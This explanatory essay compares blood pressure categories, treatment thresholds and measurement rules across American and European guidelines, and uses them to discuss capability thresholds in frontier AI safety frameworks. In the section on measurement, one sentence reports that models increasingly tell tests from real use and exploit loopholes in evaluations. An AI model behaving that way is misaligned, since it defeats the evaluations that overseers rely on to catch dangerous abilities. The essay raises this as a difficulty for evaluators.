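# Why the Same Blood Pressure Reading Gets Different Labels, and What That Suggests for AI Capability Thresholds

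## What do blood pressure cut-offs and AI capability thresholds have in common?

Doctors sort blood pressure readings into categories such as normal, elevated and hypertension (high blood pressure). Several medical societies publish these categories, with different cut-offs. A person whose readings average 128/82 has hypertension by the American categories and normal blood pressure by one of the two European sets. *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) classifies a lower number between 80 and 89 as stage 1 hypertension, even when the higher number is under 130. *2023 ESH Guidelines for the management of arterial hypertension* (Mancia, Kreutz and colleagues, 2023) lists 120 to 129 over 80 to 84 as normal.

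Companies that build the most advanced AI models also set cut-offs. They test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and decide in advance how much of that ability calls for stronger safeguards. Each company writes its own thresholds. Medical societies still label the same blood pressure reading differently, even though they have decades of data and a shared unit of measurement. This raises the questions of how much it matters that AI developers' thresholds differ, and which parts of them, if any, should be the same for everyone. None of the medical guidelines or AI documents cited here makes this comparison, and differences between the two fields limit what one can teach the other.

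### What a reading measures

The European Society of Cardiology, in *ESC Patient Guidelines Hypertension* (2025), describes blood pressure as the pressure of the blood flowing through the arteries and compares it with the air pressure in a car tyre. The higher number, the systolic pressure, is the pressure when the heart contracts and pushes blood out. The lower number, the diastolic pressure, is the pressure when the heart relaxes between beats. The unit, millimetres of mercury (mmHg), comes from older instruments in which the pressure held up a column of mercury. Clinics still use the unit, although they have given up the mercury and many now use an electronic cuff.

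The risk of heart attack and stroke rises with blood pressure, and there is no point at which the danger suddenly begins. Mancia and colleagues cite a 2002 analysis by the Prospective Studies Collaboration, which found that the risk of dying from heart disease or stroke doubled with each additional 20 mmHg of systolic pressure, or each additional 10 mmHg of diastolic pressure. The relationship starts at about 115/75, which is below every medical society's cut-off for hypertension. If risk doubles every 20 mmHg, a rise of *d* mmHg multiplies it by 2^(*d*/20). Two otherwise similar people with systolic pressures of 129 and 131 therefore differ in risk by only about 7%, even though they fall on opposite sides of an American cut-off.

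Mancia and colleagues therefore call the definition of hypertension "arbitrary", but they defend it on practical grounds because a cut-off makes it simpler to diagnose people and decide whom to treat. They put theirs at the pressure above which treatment did more good than inaction in clinical trials. The European Society of Cardiology said it added "elevated blood pressure" to the title of its guideline, *2024 ESC Clinical Practice Guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure* (2024), because the scale is continuous. So the societies agree that there is no natural boundary but disagree about where a useful one should go.

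### Who writes the guidelines

In a clinical guideline, a panel of specialists reviews the research on a condition and recommends how doctors should diagnose and treat it. The current American one is the *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure*, by Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025). The American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology (ACC), which have published heart guidelines since 1980, led the work, and eleven other organisations collaborated and endorsed the result. The writing committee included heart and kidney specialists, a neurologist, nurses, a pharmacist and a patient advocate. Members volunteer their time, and the two lead organisations accept no commercial support for the guidelines. One member left the committee after disclosing relationships with two drug companies.

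The panels grade each recommendation for its strength and, separately, for the quality of the evidence behind it. Both panels give their own blood pressure categories the highest strength, but neither claims that the best kind of evidence favors its scheme over others. Jones and colleagues recommend that doctors sort adults into normal, elevated, stage 1 and stage 2, and they rate the evidence as moderate, from nonrandomized studies. Mancia and colleagues recommend a different set of categories and give the evidence the lowest of their three grades.

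Guidelines advise doctors without binding them. Jones and colleagues write that their recommendations fit most patients in most circumstances and "should not replace clinical judgment". Mancia and colleagues likewise write that recommendations rest on averages and that the right decision for one patient may differ. Jones and colleagues acknowledge, though, that regulators and those who pay for care may also draw on the recommendations.

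Four bodies matter for the comparison. The AHA and ACC write their guidelines together, so they count here as one, the AHA/ACC. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) represents heart specialists, and the European Society of Hypertension (ESH) represents doctors and researchers who work on high blood pressure. The International Society of Hypertension (ISH) represents doctors and researchers in that field worldwide.

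The ESH published its first guideline in 2003, after the Italian physician Alberto Zanchetti argued that Europe should state its own view instead of relying on documents from the World Health Organization or the United States. The ESH and ESC then wrote joint guidelines in 2007, 2013 and 2018. The partnership ended before the next edition. Mancia and colleagues, who give the ESH's side, say the ESC did not want to continue it. The ESH published alone in 2023, and the ESC followed in 2024. *A review of the 2024 ESC Guidelines on elevated blood pressure* (Lauder and Mahfoud, 2024) notes that the ESH did not contribute to the ESC's guideline.

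Europe has had two guidelines since then. Both start hypertension at 140/90, but the ESC added a category below that line, "elevated blood pressure", which includes 128/82 (European Society of Cardiology, *Key take aways*). The AHA/ACC, the ESC and the ESH therefore each give the same reading a different name. The ISH endorsed the ESH's 2023 document and later its short version, *2024 European Society of Hypertension clinical practice guidelines* (Kreutz, Brunström and colleagues, 2024), which condenses almost 200 pages for family doctors and other busy clinicians.

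### Frontier AI and its thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The wide variety of tasks these models can perform is part of the safety problem, because a model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may also help someone make a weapon. Many developers have responded by publishing a safety framework, a policy on how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary when the report came out in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

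Most frontier AI safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, describes these in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as specific abilities that may make a model an unacceptable risk to society unless the developer adds safeguards. Its example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

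Suppose a developer adopts that example as its threshold. It then needs an evaluation, a test of what the model can do under stated conditions. It might ask two groups with no training in biology to plan the work, one using the model and the internet and the other using only the internet, and have specialists score the plans. The gap between the groups' scores would measure the model's uplift, which is how much it helps people beyond what they could do without it. If the uplift passes a level the developer chose beforehand, the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters that block requests of this kind. Real results are often less clear, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

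A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, usually as a combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a template: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators already set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail.

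A capability is only an indirect sign of harm, which is what everyone wants to limit. The same ability may be far more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a company keeps for its own staff. But developers can test for an ability today, whereas estimating harm requires guesses about who will misuse the model, how often, and how well other defences will hold. The Centre's researchers recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions. The researchers add that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the risk limit, and that this limit should arguably play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates become reliable.

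Medicine already combines a measurement with an estimate of risk. Blood pressure is like an AI capability in that doctors can measure it directly, but it matters because of the heart attacks and strokes that may follow. The AHA/ACC guideline uses both blood pressure and a patient's estimated chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years to advise who should start drugs. That estimate comes from PREVENT, a set of equations that researchers built from the records of 3.2 million people. Even with so many recorded outcomes, risk estimates can be badly wrong. Jones and colleagues report that the equations PREVENT replaced overstated risk twofold when researchers checked them against 3.3 million American adults. The researchers could find that error because they could count what had happened to the patients. AI developers have few such records for the catastrophes that most concern them, so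 a similar error in their estimates could go unnoticed.

### The four parts of a threshold system

In both fields, anyone who sets up a threshold system has to decide what to measure, how to measure it, where to put the cut-off, and what to do when a result passes it. Two systems can match on some of these decisions and differ on others, and comparing their labels alone will not show where they differ.

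The societies all measure arterial pressure, but the same label can mean different things. In the American guideline, "stage 2" means a pressure of 140/90 or more. In the ESH guideline, pressure determines a patient's "grade", while "stage 2" means that the patient has organ damage, diabetes or moderate kidney disease. Someone with 145/92 and no complications is therefore at stage 2 in the American guideline and stage 1 in the ESH guideline. In AI, people still disagree about what to measure. Besides capability and risk, some thresholds use the amount of computing power that went into training a model. This is easy to obtain, but the Frontier Model Forum considers it useful at best as a first filter, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

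A result also depends on how it was measured. Jones and colleagues consider a single blood pressure reading inadequate for a clinical decision because readings vary at random, so they base their categories on an average of at least two readings on each of at least two occasions. An AI evaluation result depends on the tools the model can use, its computing budget, the number of attempts it gets and the safeguards in force. AI evaluators also face a problem with no close medical equivalent. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release.

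A cut-off needs a rule for unclear cases as well as a number. When the systolic and diastolic pressures fall into different categories, the AHA/ACC and the ESH both use the higher one. Under this rule, 128/82 counts as hypertension in the United States, although 128 alone would only be elevated. For AI, the unclear case is an inconclusive test. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger were, in effect, treating an inconclusive result as if the threshold had been crossed. A developer that waits for proof of danger has a looser threshold, even if its written wording is identical.

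In both fields, choosing a label and choosing a response are separate decisions. An American doctor who tells a patient with 128/82 that they have stage 1 hypertension need not prescribe drugs that day. For adults at lower ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, the guideline recommends first trying three to six months of changes in diet, exercise and other habits. An AI developer can respond to a crossed threshold by restricting who may use the model, protecting it better against theft, or delaying its release. Two developers may label a model differently but protect it equally well, or give it the same label but protect it very differently. The effect of a cut-off also depends on the test used with it. A developer with a strict cut-off and a weak test may miss a dangerous model that another developer, with a looser cut-off and a more thorough test, would catch.

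## What does each body call the same reading, and what does it advise?

The table shows how the four bodies classify pressure measured in a clinic. If a patient's systolic and diastolic pressures fall in rows with different labels, the more serious label applies. Home and ambulatory readings have their own cut-offs.

| Reading (mmHg) | AHA/ACC 2025 | ESC 2024 | ESH 2023 | ISH 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
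| Systolic under 120 | Normal | Non-elevated | Optimal | Normal |
| Systolic 120–129 | Elevated | Elevated | Normal | Normal |
| Systolic 130–139 | Stage 1 hypertension | Elevated | High-normal | High-normal |
| Systolic 140–159 | Stage 2 hypertension | Hypertension | Grade 1 hypertension | Grade 1 hypertension |
| Systolic 160–179 | Stage 2 hypertension | Hypertension | Grade 2 hypertension | Grade 2 hypertension |
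| Systolic 180 or more | Stage 2 hypertension | Hypertension | Grade 3 hypertension | Grade 2 hypertension |
| Diastolic under 70 | Normal | Non-elevated | Optimal | Normal |
| Diastolic 70–79 | Normal | Elevated | Optimal | Normal |
| Diastolic 80–84 | Stage 1 hypertension | Elevated | Normal | Normal |
| Diastolic 85–89 | Stage 1 hypertension | Elevated | High-normal | High-normal |
| Diastolic 90–99 | Stage 2 hypertension | Hypertension | Grade 1 hypertension | Grade 1 hypertension |
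| Diastolic 100–109 | Stage 2 hypertension | Hypertension | Grade 2 hypertension | Grade 2 hypertension |
| Diastolic 110 or more | Stage 2 hypertension | Hypertension | Grade 3 hypertension | Grade 2 hypertension |

The ESC and the ISH apply this rule too. They put "or" between the systolic and diastolic pressures, so either one can move a patient up a category.

The ESH's ranges date from 2003, according to *The Evolution of Hypertension Guidelines Over the Last 20+ Years*. *European Hypertension Guidelines* (Zeniodi, Tsaganos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ESH kept its old categories below 140/90 in 2023, while the ESC replaced them with two broad ones. Lauder and Mahfoud point out that the ESC also has no subdivisions above 140/90.

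### Four readings under four guidelines

The AHA/ACC and the ISH call 118/72 normal, and the ESH calls it optimal. The ESC calls it elevated, because its lowest category requires a diastolic pressure below 70. The AHA/ACC has the lowest cut-off for hypertension, but the ESC is stricter at 118/72, so no body is the strictest at every reading.

The ESC's label has a small practical effect even here. Zeniodi and colleagues report that the ESC advises a check at least every three years for adults under 40, but every year for anyone with elevated pressure who does not yet qualify for drugs. A healthy 35-year-old with a reading of 118/72 should therefore come back in a year, while one with 118/68 can wait up to three years.

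The AHA/ACC calls 128/82 stage 1 hypertension, the ESC calls it elevated, and the ESH and ISH both call it normal. At 134/78, the AHA/ACC label is still stage 1 hypertension, while the ESH and ISH call the pressure high-normal. The systolic pressure determines those three labels. The ESC calls this reading elevated too, and both 134 and 78 fall in its elevated range.

All four bodies agree that someone with 145/92 has hypertension, but their labels suggest different degrees of seriousness. The AHA/ACC puts this patient in stage 2, its highest category, while the ESH and the ISH use grade 1, their lowest category of hypertension.

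"Normal" is the most confusing label, and the AHA/ACC and ESH ranges for it do not overlap. The ESH calls all of the AHA/ACC's normal readings optimal, and its own normal readings count as elevated or stage 1 hypertension under the AHA/ACC categories. The ISH calls readings in both ranges normal. "Elevated" is also ambiguous. The AHA/ACC uses it for a systolic pressure of 120 to 129 with a diastolic pressure under 80. The ESC's "elevated" covers that band, all of AHA/ACC stage 1, and the part of AHA/ACC normal where the diastolic pressure is 70 to 79.

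In a commentary for the European Renal Best Practice group, Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026) complain that this makes it harder for doctors to communicate with one another, with students and with the public. They add that without an agreed definition of hypertension, it is hard to convey who took part in a clinical trial, and therefore who its results apply to.

### Labels, treatment thresholds and targets

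A label describes a reading. A treatment threshold is the pressure at which a guideline advises drugs, often only for some patients. A treatment target is the pressure those drugs should achieve. A single guideline can use a different number for each.

The ESC reserves the word "hypertension" for pressures of 140/90 or more, but advises drugs from 130/80 for people at high risk. Some of the people it advises to take blood pressure drugs therefore do not have hypertension by its own definition. Its treatment target is a systolic pressure of 120 to 129 and a diastolic pressure of 70 to 79, so a patient who reaches the target still has what the ESC calls "elevated" blood pressure.

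A body can also change its advice without changing its labels. In 2017 the Americans called 134/78 stage 1 hypertension, but for people at lower risk they advised drugs only from 140/90. In the 2025 American guideline, Jones and colleagues kept the label but lowered that threshold to 130/80 for people whose pressure stays high after trying lifestyle changes.

### How PREVENT and SCORE2 estimate risk

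Between 130 and 139, the decision to prescribe depends mainly on the patient's overall risk. The AHA/ACC and the ESC both automatically count people with cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease as high-risk. The ESC adds people with organ damage from high blood pressure and those with familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of very high cholesterol. For everyone else, the doctor calculates a ten-year risk.

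American doctors use PREVENT, and the AHA/ACC sets the risk cut-off at 7.5%. The ESC and ESH recommend the SCORE2 equations, or a version of them for people aged 70 and over. The ESC's risk cut-off for prescribing drugs to people with readings below 140/90 is 10%.

The two scores count different events, so the American cut-off, though 2.5 percentage points lower, is not necessarily stricter. PREVENT estimates the chance of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure (when the heart cannot pump enough blood). SCORE2 counts heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. A patient who develops heart failure and survives it therefore counts only in PREVENT.

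Suppose 1,000 people have the same age, blood pressure and other characteristics. Over ten years, 70 of them have a heart attack or stroke, and another 15 develop heart failure alone and survive. Even if both scores predicted these events perfectly, PREVENT would put each person's risk at 8.5% and SCORE2 would put it at 7%, because only PREVENT counts the 15 heart failure cases. Their PREVENT risk is above the American cut-off of 7.5%, but a doctor who compared their SCORE2 result with that cut-off would wrongly conclude that they were below it.

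The scores also use different information. The journal Practice Nurse lists SCORE2's five inputs as age, sex, smoking, systolic pressure and non-HDL cholesterol (total cholesterol minus the "good" kind). PREVENT also uses kidney function and whether the patient takes a statin, and can include how deprived their neighbourhood is. The ESC considers deprivation too, but only after the calculation. If SCORE2 gives a result between 5% and 10%, a doctor can move the patient into the high-risk group because of other factors, such as deprivation, a family history of early heart disease, or pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy). Some people with a score of 6% therefore qualify for drugs, even though the ESC's usual threshold is 10%.

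Pastore, Carmona De Azevedo Bellagamba and colleagues warn in *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* (2025) that doctors cannot use PREVENT and SCORE2 interchangeably without reliable studies validating them in other populations. Percentages from different risk tools can differ widely. For example, Kanbay and colleagues equate 7.5% on PREVENT with 15% on the Framingham score, an older American tool.

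Comparisons over time have the same problem. The 2017 American guideline set its cut-off at 10%, using the older equations that later proved to overstate risk twofold, so a score of 10% would have meant a real risk of roughly 5%. Those equations also did not count heart failure. The change from 10% to 7.5% is therefore not enough to tell whether the Americans made it easier or harder to qualify for drugs.

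### One reading in three patients

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman has blood pressure averaging 134/78 over several visits. In one version of her case, she is otherwise healthy, and both scores put her ten-year risk below 5%. In the second, she has type 2 diabetes but no heart disease. In the third, she has coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Each body gives her the same label in all three versions, because its label for 134/78 doesn't depend on her other conditions, but the advice changes a great deal.

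If she is at low risk, only the AHA/ACC would have her take drugs. Jones and colleagues recommend them if, after the three to six months of lifestyle changes, her systolic pressure is still at least 130 or her diastolic pressure at least 80. The American panel gives this advice its highest strength of recommendation, although Kanbay and colleagues describe it as only "reasonable". The ESC would keep her on lifestyle changes and check her pressure every year. The ESH advises against drugs for people with high-normal pressure and low to moderate risk, according to Zeniodi and colleagues. The ISH also suggests lifestyle changes and reserves drugs at this level for patients with a compelling medical reason.

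If she has diabetes, two of the bodies support drug treatment and two normally don't. The AHA/ACC recommends drugs alongside lifestyle changes, with no waiting period. The ESC (2024) recommends three months of lifestyle changes for people with elevated pressure before doctors consider drugs. If her pressure is still 130/80 or more after that, she qualifies for drugs because of her diabetes. For people under 60 with type 2 diabetes, the ESC prefers doctors to estimate the risk first, using a version of SCORE2 made for the disease. The ESH and ISH would not normally prescribe drugs at 134/78. *Targets for treatment and optimal strategies for managing hypertension in 2025* (van den Born, Bejan-Angoulvant et al., 2025) reports that both bodies limit drugs in this range to people with a history of cardiovascular disease, particularly coronary disease.

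The American wording is inconsistent. In a summary of what is new, Jones and colleagues give the threshold for people with diabetes as 130 systolic "and" 80 diastolic, which would exclude a woman with 134/78. Elsewhere they write it as 130/80, and for low-risk patients they use "or". If doctors followed the summary literally, they would eventually treat a healthy woman with this reading but not one with diabetes. The panel is very unlikely to have meant that.

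If she has coronary disease, the bodies nearly agree. The AHA/ACC recommends drugs now, and the ESC recommends them if three months of lifestyle changes do not bring her below 130/80. The ESH also supports drugs, but reviewers disagree about how firmly. Zeniodi and colleagues write that doctors "should" start treatment, while van den Born and colleagues write that the ESH only advises considering it. The ISH's position is less clear because van den Born and colleagues group it with the ESH, but its specific advice on coronary disease is to lower pressure once it reaches 140/90.

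### Where different labels lead to the same treatment

Kanbay and colleagues conclude that the American and European guidelines mostly agree on who should receive drugs. That is fair for people with heart disease and for people whose pressure is 140/90 or more. It is less accurate for people with diabetes at 134/78, because the ESC would treat them and the ESH generally would not. Kanbay and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold for low-risk people between 130 and 139. For them, the American label of hypertension can lead to medication, while the European labels of "elevated" and "high-normal" do not.

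The contrast is even greater for a low-risk person with a reading of 128/82. An American doctor would recommend drugs if the diastolic pressure stayed at 80 or more after the trial of lifestyle changes, whereas the ESH calls that reading normal.

The same label can also lead to different treatment. At 145/92 all four bodies diagnose hypertension, and van den Born and colleagues note that all four recommend drugs at this level whatever the patient's overall risk. They differ on when to start. The ESC recommends drugs as soon as the diagnosis is confirmed. The AHA/ACC also recommends them without a lifestyle trial, preferably as two medicines in one pill. The ESH allows some patients to try lifestyle changes alone first. Kanbay and colleagues say this option applies to readings of about 140 to 150 systolic and 90 to 95 diastolic, in people with no symptoms, organ damage, cardiovascular disease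 or kidney disease. Zeniodi and colleagues report that the delay can last up to three to six months. A low-risk patient with 145/92 could therefore get a prescription from a doctor following the ESC, but only advice about salt and exercise at first from a doctor following the ESH.

### How low should treatment go?

For most patients the targets are close together. The AHA/ACC recommends below 130/80 for all adults, with extra considerations for those who are pregnant, live in institutions or have a limited life expectancy. The ESC recommends 120 to 129 systolic and 70 to 79 diastolic. The ESH aims first for below 140/80, then for below 130/80 in people up to 64 and most people up to 79, provided they tolerate the drugs well. The ISH aims for below 130/80 in people with diabetes or coronary disease, or below 140/80 if they are elderly.

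The order of these goals matters for the 62-year-old with coronary disease. Her untreated pressure of 134/78 already meets the ESH's first goal, so any drugs would be for its second. The ESC had the same two-step approach until 2024, but it now asks doctors to aim for 120 to 129 from the start and to relax the target for patients who cannot tolerate it. John William McEvoy, who co-chaired the panel, describes this in the ESC's announcement as a move from "opting in" to "opting out" of more intensive treatment.

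If drugs bring her blood pressure to 124/74, she meets the targets of all four bodies, but they disagree about whether to lower it further. Kanbay and colleagues report that the AHA/ACC encourages doctors to aim for a systolic pressure below 120, while the ESH advises them not to aim below 120/70. The ESC's systolic target range goes no lower than 120.

The gap is wider for older patients. The ESC treats people under 85 like younger adults unless they are moderately or severely frail, so a fit man of 82 with 145/92 should start drugs and aim for a systolic pressure of 120 to 129. The ESH usually waits until systolic pressure reaches 160 in people aged 80 or over, though it lets doctors start earlier in individual cases. For treated patients over 80, it prefers a systolic pressure of 140 to 150, or 130 to 139 if they tolerate treatment well. Both European bodies say the man has hypertension,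 but the ESH would probably not treat him, and his untreated systolic pressure of 145 is already within its 140 to 150 target.

### The ISH's two tiers

The ISH wrote its guideline for use worldwide, including in places where patients may struggle to get drugs, tests or repeat appointments. van den Born and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of deaths related to hypertension occur in low- and middle-income countries. They also report that only 23% of women and 18% of men with hypertension worldwide have it under control.

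The ISH therefore sets two standards of care. "Optimal" care follows the evidence as richer health systems would apply it. "Essential" care is the minimum the ISH thinks patients should receive where resources are limited. The choice depends more on the clinic than on the country, because rich and poor countries alike have both well-equipped and poorly equipped areas.

The ISH uses the same blood pressure categories in both of its tiers, but its treatment advice differs. Van den Born and colleagues describe the optimal tier as similar to the ESH's advice. Where resources are limited, the ISH advises immediate drug treatment from 160/100, and lifestyle changes first for low-risk people between 140/90 and 159/99. Both bodies would therefore label a low-risk patient's reading of 155/97 grade 1 hypertension, but the ESH would advise prescribing drugs at once, while the ISH would advise starting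 with lifestyle changes at a clinic short of drugs.

This arrangement directs scarce drugs to the people most likely to benefit, without telling anyone else that their pressure is normal. But researchers have run few studies in poorly resourced clinics, so the ISH often had to rely on expert opinion when it set the essential tier. The ISH also acknowledges that some clinics cannot provide even that level of care, which includes several visits to confirm a diagnosis and pills that combine two drugs.

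## Does the way of measuring change the label?

The categories compared so far apply to pressure measured in a clinic. One woman may have a pressure of 145/92 at her doctor's, 133/83 at home and 115/68 asleep, and all three readings can be accurate. Her label depends on where and when someone measures her pressure, and on how they combine several readings into one. The societies' rules for these steps differ in places, so two societies could label her differently even if they shared a clinic cut-off.

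### Why clinic, home and night-time readings differ

Blood pressure changes with every heartbeat and with movement, stress and sleep. Many people's pressure rises when a doctor or nurse measures it (the white-coat effect). At home, patients take many readings over days or weeks, so a single unusual one matters less. According to Jones and colleagues, an ambulatory monitor takes a reading every 15 to 30 minutes by day and every 30 to 60 minutes at night. Its readings therefore cover ordinary activity as well as sleep, when pressure usually falls.

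The 24-hour average is lower than the daytime one because it includes the night. Someone who spends 16 hours awake at 135/85 and 8 hours asleep at 120/70 has a systolic average of (16 × 135 + 8 × 120) ÷ 24, which is 130. The same calculation gives a diastolic average of 80. Most medical societies use these figures as the matching cut-offs: 135/85 for daytime, 120/70 for night and 130/80 for 24 hours.

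No fixed conversion works for every patient, partly because the gap between clinic and daytime readings depends on age. *What did we learn from the International Databases on Ambulatory and Home* (Asayama, Stolarz-Skrzypek and colleagues, 2023) reports an analysis of more than 11,000 people who took no blood pressure drugs. Daytime systolic pressure averaged 6 mmHg higher than clinic pressure in people aged 18 to 30, but 13 mmHg lower in those aged 70 or over.

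### How researchers match the cut-offs

*The HOPE Asia Network consensus on blood pressure measurements* (Shin, 2023) describes a change in how researchers match readings taken by different methods. They once relied on the statistics of the readings. For example, they could take the percentage of people whose clinic readings exceeded 140/90 and find the home pressure that the same percentage exceeded. More recent work matches readings by the harm that follows them.

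Asayama and colleagues derived thresholds for ambulatory pressure from the pooled records of 11,152 people in 13 populations. Over a median follow-up of 13.9 years, 1,988 of these people had a cardiovascular event. The researchers calculated the ten-year risk for people with a clinic pressure of 140/90, adjusting for differences such as age and smoking, and then found the ambulatory pressures that carried the same risk. These were 135.6/87.1 by day, 118.1/72.5 at night and 128.7/80.7 over 24 hours, which the researchers rounded to the nearest 5 to get 135/85, 120/70 and 130/80.

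The table shows the resulting cut-offs.

| Where and when | AHA/ACC, equivalent to stage 1 | AHA/ACC, equivalent to stage 2 | ESC, ESH and ISH, hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 130/80 | 140/90 | 140/90 |
| Home | 130/80 | 135/85 | 135/85 |
| Daytime | 130/80 | 135/85 | 135/85 |
| Night-time | 110/65 | 120/70 | 120/70 |
| 24 hours | 125/75 | 130/80 | 130/80 |

The ISH values come from a summary by Buelt, Richards and Jones (2021) in *Hypertension*. *The role of the EASIX score in patients with hypertension* lists the same ambulatory values for the ESC. BMJ Best Practice gives these figures, and 135/85 for home readings, alongside the ESH's graded categories. The ESC and ESH have both kept the home cut-off from their joint 2018 guideline.

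All the bodies therefore agree on what a clinic reading of 140/90 corresponds to outside the clinic. The Americans also need equivalents for 130/80, because they start hypertension there. In their table, the gap between clinic and home readings widens as pressure rises. A clinic reading of 130/80 corresponds to the same reading at home, but 160/100 in the clinic corresponds to 145/90 at home.

These matches are approximate. Jones and colleagues warn that the data are mostly observational and come mainly from Europe, Australia and Asia, with little from the United States. The home values are particularly uncertain, and Shin notes that researchers disagree about them. When the group that produced the ambulatory figures matched home readings by risk, a clinic pressure of 140/90 corresponded to 130/85 at home, with the systolic value 5 mmHg below the guidelines' home cut-off.

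### A home average of 133/83

Suppose a man measures his pressure at home for a week and averages 133/83. By the American equivalents, he is above 130/80, which corresponds to stage 1 hypertension. The ESC would call his pressure elevated. The ESH and ISH would say he does not have hypertension at home, because he is below 135/85.

These disagreements are much the same as those over a clinic reading of 133/83, but at home they cover only systolic pressures of 130 to 134, instead of 130 to 139. All four bodies would therefore count a home average of 137/83 as hypertension, though they would disagree about the same reading in a clinic.

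If the risk-matched home values are right and 130 at home carries the same risk as 140 in the clinic, this man's systolic pressure is already as dangerous as a clinic reading that the ESC would call hypertension. The European societies could then lower their home cut-off without changing how much risk they think should count as hypertension.

### How each body confirms a diagnosis

The AHA/ACC gives its strongest recommendation to confirming suspected hypertension with home or ambulatory readings. In the more detailed advice, however, Jones and colleagues merely call it "reasonable" to check whether untreated people with a clinic pressure from 130/80 up to 160/100 have high pressure only in the clinic. At 160/100 or above, they advise prompt treatment because few people with clinic readings that high have normal pressure elsewhere.

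The ESC also prefers to confirm a diagnosis with readings taken outside the clinic, but accepts repeated clinic readings where that is not feasible. Lauder and Mahfoud report that the ESC applies the same rule to people with elevated pressure and a high risk of cardiovascular disease, for whom the result may decide whether they take drugs. PACE-CME's *New classification in 2024 ESC guidelines for management of elevated BP* (2024) lists this emphasis on out-of-office measurement among the guideline's highlights.

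The ESH relies more on clinic readings. According to Zeniodi and colleagues, it asks doctors to confirm a high reading on at least two clinic visits, unless the patient has very high pressure, symptoms, organ damage or cardiovascular disease. It encourages additional readings from home and ambulatory monitoring. The ISH also normally asks doctors to repeat the measurement, after one to four weeks. Buelt and colleagues write that it allows a diagnosis from a single reading only when the reading is 180/110 or more and the patient has evidence of cardiovascular disease that needs immediate treatment.

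Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has a firmer rule. According to GPnotebook's *Home BP monitoring*, doctors should offer ambulatory monitoring to anyone with a clinic pressure of 140/90 or more, and home monitoring to those who cannot tolerate ambulatory monitoring.

A patient might have a blood pressure of 145/92 at two clinic visits and 125/78 at home. A doctor following the ESH's minimum procedure could diagnose her with hypertension without learning the home reading. A doctor following NICE or the ESC's preferred route would look for that reading and conclude that her pressure is high only in the clinic.

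### White-coat and masked hypertension

White-coat hypertension is blood pressure that is high in the clinic but normal outside it, and masked hypertension is the reverse. Strictly, both terms apply only to people who are not taking blood pressure drugs.

Whether someone has white-coat or masked hypertension depends on the cut-offs. The woman with 145/92 in the clinic and 133/83 at home has white-coat hypertension according to the ESC, ESH and ISH, because her home reading is below their home cut-off. The AHA/ACC counts both readings as high, so by its definition she has sustained hypertension. If her clinic reading were 126/78 instead, she would have masked hypertension according to the AHA/ACC and no hypertension according to the other three bodies.

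Specialists still argue about whether white-coat hypertension is dangerous. Asayama and colleagues describe a study that matched 653 untreated people who had it with 653 people of similar age whose pressure was normal both in and out of the clinic. The study followed them for a median of 10.6 years. Among the 494 pairs with few other risk factors, 37 people with white-coat hypertension had a cardiovascular event, compared with 32 people with normal pressure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 159 high-risk pairs, the numbers were 33 and 16, and after adjustment the white-coat group had about twice the risk. The excess risk appeared only in people aged 60 or over.

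Other studies have found a higher risk. One in Taiwan estimated that white-coat hypertension multiplied the risk of cardiovascular death by 5.6, but the plausible range, from 1.2 to 25.6, is too wide to be much use. Asayama and colleagues attribute the dispute largely to loose definitions and to studies that counted deaths but not nonfatal heart attacks and strokes. They helped build the databases that support their view. Still, Jones and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from systematic reviews, which found anything from no extra risk to a moderate increase, possibly confined to older people already at high risk.

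The evidence on masked hypertension is more consistent. In an analysis of 7,030 people followed for a median of 9.5 years, 13.7% of those with masked hypertension and 22.5% of those with sustained hypertension had a cardiovascular event. After adjustment for age and other factors, the risk was 62% higher with masked hypertension and 80% higher with sustained hypertension than with normal pressure. Clinic readings alone would have missed the 1,024 people in the masked group.

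Finding these people is difficult because the diagnosis is unstable. In a Chinese study of 45 patients, only 28 still had masked hypertension four weeks later. Jones and colleagues report that treating masked hypertension with drugs may reduce organ damage, but nobody yet knows whether the drugs prevent heart attacks and strokes in these patients. In the trials that showed such benefits, doses were adjusted according to clinic readings.

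Clinic readings therefore remain the basis of treatment thresholds, even though ambulatory readings predict harm somewhat better. Asayama and colleagues report that adding 24-hour or night-time pressure to other measurements improved predictions of cardiovascular events only slightly.

### Seven ways to average three readings

Even within one clinic visit, a patient's label can depend on which readings are averaged. Suppose a patient's three readings are 146/86, 138/84 and 136/84. The average of all three is 140/85, but the average of the last two is 137/84. Under the American categories, the first average is stage 2 hypertension and the second is stage 1. Under the ESC's, the first is hypertension and the second is elevated blood pressure.

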